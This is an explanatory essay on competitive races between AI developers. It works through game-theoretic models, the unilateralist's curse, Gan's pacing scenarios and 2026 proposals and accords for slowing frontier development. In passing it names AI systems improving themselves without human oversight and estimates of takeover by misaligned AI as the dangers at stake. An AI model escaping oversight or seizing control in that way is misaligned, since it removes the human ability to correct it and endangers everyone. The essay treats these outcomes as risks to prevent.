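AI can belong to more than one reference class. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares it to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for how it spreads. Makrehchi concludes that AI's typical effects will be predictable and manageable, but that a small part of the range of outcomes could be unlike anything in the past. He proposes five tests to determine which pattern AI is following.

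| What to watch | Signs of continuity | Signs of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of performance | Simple trends keep working | They fail suddenly across many fields |
| Self-improvement | People oversee how AI systems improve | Systems substantially improve themselves without oversight |
| Governance | Audits and incident reports reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data limit progress | Those limits disappear |
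| Society | Schools, laws and job markets adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

These are sensible things to monitor, and the incidents of 2026 bear directly on the governance test. But most of the tests measure typical effects, and performance trends could stay smooth until a system became able to do something disastrous.

Makrehchi finds no true break in history, because societies eventually absorbed even the largest shocks. One of his examples is the exchange of people, plants and diseases between continents after 1492. Europe absorbed that shock, but most of the native population of the Americas died. His list also has survivorship bias, as every such history does, because it can include only shocks that left people alive to record them.

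Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they consider the median outcome and haven't tried to estimate probabilities. The median outcome of technology Q is a gain of 1. Even if they are right about slow adoption, ordinary jobs and ordinary regulation, AI could still carry a chance of ruin that outweighs all of it. Someone could also believe that AI is 90% likely to be the best technology ever invented and still consider the other 10% a reason to hold back.

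For most uses of AI, such as coding assistants and customer service, Makrehchi recommends familiar tools like standards, audits and legal liability. For the most dangerous uses, he would add limits on capabilities, release in stages, and a way to switch systems off. This division is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear technology, where power stations and bombs are separate machines. The same general-purpose AI model may write a company's software and look for weaknesses in someone else's, so a regulator who limits the second ability will often limit the first.

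## Does caution still pay when rivals do not wait?

A regulator can restrict AI only in its own country, and a company can hold back only its own models. But most of the arguments for caution so far have assumed a single decision-maker. Bostrom's timing model, for example, calculates the best date to launch superintelligence as if somebody could choose it for everyone, and the adjustable speed limit applied to only one firm. When there are several developers, one that waits may just let another go first.

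Rivalry also gives each developer a reason to take risks that it would not want every developer to take. The winner keeps much of the gain from a dangerous technology, but a catastrophe hurts everyone, including developers who held back.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold back or race to build a powerful AI. Winning is worth +10, losing to the rival is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −90 to both. If both hold back, both get 0. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the possible win and loss cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe. The table gives the expected result for one developer.

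| Chance of catastrophe | Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| 5% | Race | +5 | −4.5 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −26 |
| 20% | Race | −10 | −18 |

At a 5% risk, each developer does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Both therefore race and expect −4.5, although they would each get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each developer would gain 5 by breaking the promise while the other kept it. A penalty of more than 5 for racing would make mutual restraint stable.

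At a 20% risk, racing alone has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so a developer that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, even without a penalty for racing. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, uses a game of this kind to dispute the common claim that rivals have no choice but to keep racing. If winning brings a benefit of W and a catastrophe does harm of D, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

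But mutual racing is stable too. At a 20% risk, a developer whose rival is racing expects −18 if it races and −26 if it doesn't, because staying out doesn't protect it from a catastrophe. It should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will. At a 12% risk, just above the risk threshold, that chance would have to be at least 81%. A worse payoff from losing doesn't change the risk threshold, but it does raise the confidence needed to hold back. If losing were worth −50 instead of −10, the confidence needed at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 71%.

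Whether leaders race depends on the risk they perceive and how much they want to win. One reader of the post pointed out that, for a leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who valued winning as much as they feared a catastrophe would race even if no one else did, as long as they thought the risk of catastrophe was below 50%.

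Another assumption of the game is that a second racer adds no danger. If racing together raised the risk from 20% to 30%, for example because both developers cut safety tests, joining the race would be worth −27, and holding back would be better whatever the rival did. The argument "If we don't build it, they will" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a developer that joins the race may make its rival's AI more dangerous.

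### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers can go wrong even if they care only about the common good, as Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in their 2016 paper "The Unilateralist's Curse". In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, after which nobody can take it back.

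When any one of several people can act for all of them, the most optimistic person decides. This can lead to a bad project going ahead even if nobody is biased or selfish. Suppose that a project's true value is −1, and that each person's estimate contains an independent error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 58% in a group of five and 97% in a group of 20.

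Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position either defer to the group or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In the example, if each of the five acted only when their estimate was above about 0.8 instead of 0, the chance of a mistake would fall back to 16%.

The curse is weaker when people share the same evidence, because their errors are less independent. It can also block a worthwhile technology. If any one of 20 regulators can veto a project whose true value is +1, there is a 97% chance that at least one will wrongly do so. The curse is therefore a reason to pool judgements, and it favours caution only where any one person can go ahead, so that stopping requires everyone to hold back.

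### What makes a race more dangerous

In the simple game, developers could only race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, lets them choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will avoid a catastrophe. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

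If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At any higher safety level, the second team would prefer to overtake it by being less careful. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of catastrophe. If e is 0.5, the chance falls to 40%, and if e is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. In the paper's model, extra teams can also increase the danger, and so can knowing more about one another's progress, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take fewer precautions.

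*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

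This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep investing in it. A sincere person would do the same if stopping meant losing to rivals, though some of these executives may be insincere.

In this model, extra resources such as computing power always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With only a few firms, extra resources may let each one increase safety as well as speed, so government limits on computing power could make the outcome worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

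*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes firms that deploy AI as fast as possible despite an expected loss, and calls the conditions that produce this the "suicide region". It proposes sharing the winner's prize and making developers liable for unsafe deployment. In the two-developer game, sharing the prize would lower W, and liability would work like the penalty for racing. Because no court could collect damages after an extinction, liability has to take effect before one, for instance through compulsory insurance.

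### How much can one careful company achieve?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare restraint by one lab with a rule that applies to all labs. In its example, three AI labs compete for a commercial prize. The dangerous period starts when AI can automate the programming involved in AI research, and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts at practically everything. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

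| | Share spent on capability | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | Rivals: 35% | Not given | 57% |
| A common rule delays all three by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The best common rule for the labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab. That fall of 18 percentage points is still very large, but under the model's formula, the lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%.

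When three labs race, each goes too fast for two reasons. It counts only a third of the danger it creates, because its rivals bear the rest, and it can take the prize from them by finishing earlier. A racing lab will therefore accept another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the three labs would require if they decided together.

Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that result, so these numbers don't show that competition has such a strong effect. The model's labs also ignore revenue from customers before the race ends, which might restrain real companies. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the gap is smaller but still large.

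The models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the value of the prize relative to what every surviving lab keeps. Nobody has measured that ratio for real companies.

The labs in Gan's model could end their contest by publishing all their capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the best common rule. But partial or delayed publication would not work, and foreign rivals could read the research too.

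### Restraint that rivals can see

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but said it would be very hard to enforce such an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of why agreement is difficult even when everyone wants it.

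In one model, two firms advance a technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The danger ends only when both have stopped. Each firm wants to continue while another month of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of disaster. For example, it would accept a 1% chance of disaster for a 3% rise in profits. Once the percentage rise in profits is smaller than the chance of disaster, each firm wants to stop if its rival does.

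If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, one can safely stop first, because the other will then stop at the same point. If the news arrives after a delay, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so both go too far. When the delay is short, the average overshoot is roughly proportional to it. When the delay is very long, both may race until disaster is certain.

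Trust matters as well as speed. In one version, each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. If both consider this likely enough, they race to disaster even if neither is a fanatic. Faster monitoring can then make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

These firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, so they may stop far too late for everyone else. The model still shows that the kind of information matters, because knowing who has stopped makes this race safer, while knowing who was ahead made the race in *Racing to the Precipice* more dangerous. Ideally, an inspector would report whether a rival had stopped without revealing how far it had got, but it may be hard to check whether it has stopped without learning its progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds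 that verification slows a race during development but can make its last stage less stable.

### Proposals to pace AI

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. A week later, in August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered tentative proposals for American regulation. It uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears.

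The forecasting group lists four options, which Gan summarises in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*:

- a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months behind their best, to do AI research
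- a limit on each company's existential risk, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors

In September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Gan, he argued that slowing the growth of AI's capabilities could give researchers another year or two for safety research and testing, and that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab, company or interest group.

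### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

Proposals like these cap the chance of catastrophe in any month. They also set a deadline for reaching each new level of capability, so that a rival can't take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan's one-year limit on delay comes from that estimate.

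Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. If a month of research removes a lot of danger, a short delay is enough to stay below the ceiling. If it removes little, the delay could take years, and the regulator would miss the deadline. The regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows how much danger the research will remove.

In Gan's scenario, discussed earlier, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. The policy that comes closest to this limit is to learn first and develop later. The lab uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule exactly 12 months late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development work takes one eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety.

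This schedule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and reduces the value customers get from five years of services by 13%. Those figures apply when safety research is 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the lowest level at which both of the policy's promises hold. The 13% is an average, and customers get nothing for the first 30 months, which a real company might not survive. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version of the schedule also leaves an 8% risk but reduces the five-year value by only 4.1%.

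The AI Futures Project's 75% is a judgement, and Gan also cites lower estimates. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and in surveys the typical AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. The assumed productivity also rests on the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation based on outside risk assessments would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that cut as the effect of a year's pause.

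Two other results don't depend much on the 75%. First, a monthly ceiling on risk does not by itself keep the total risk low. The scenario's ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and if the risk stayed at that limit for all 30 months, the total would be 77%. Second, slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing, because delay adds background risk. The minimum shares of computing power would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

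In this model, the rival is only a deadline and never reacts. A real rival might steal the leader's models, or speed up once it saw a chance to win. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a form of caution that gives a rival no such opening. If the lab takes the extra computing power for safety from its customers and none from capability research, every new model still arrives on its original date. In the same scenario, this lowers a full-speed risk of 75% to 51%, or one of 25% to 14%. This kind of caution is worthwhile even if rivals never wait, as long as the company can afford to serve its customers less.

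### What governments have agreed to

The US government has so far left the pace of development to the companies. On 29 September 2026, the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to set up internal controls and a team to check them, appoint an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the pace of development, although it leaves open the possibility that governments will later make these steps law.

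Gan's racing model suggests that audits would reduce risk much less than a common rule with the same share of computing power for safety. If audits led every lab to raise that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. Part of the difference arises because labs in the model race harder when they are safer, raising the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%. They take that computing power from customers, whom they have no reason to keep happy in the model, so real companies would probably speed up less.

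A rule for American companies would still leave foreign ones free to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who could not accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a risk of more than 10% that people lose control of AI. It also warns that a race between the United States and China would make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research. In the two-developer game, however, a risk that high makes mutual restraint stable if both governments consider a catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Each government would then need a way to check that the other was holding back, and inspectors would have to develop and test it before either government had to rely on it.
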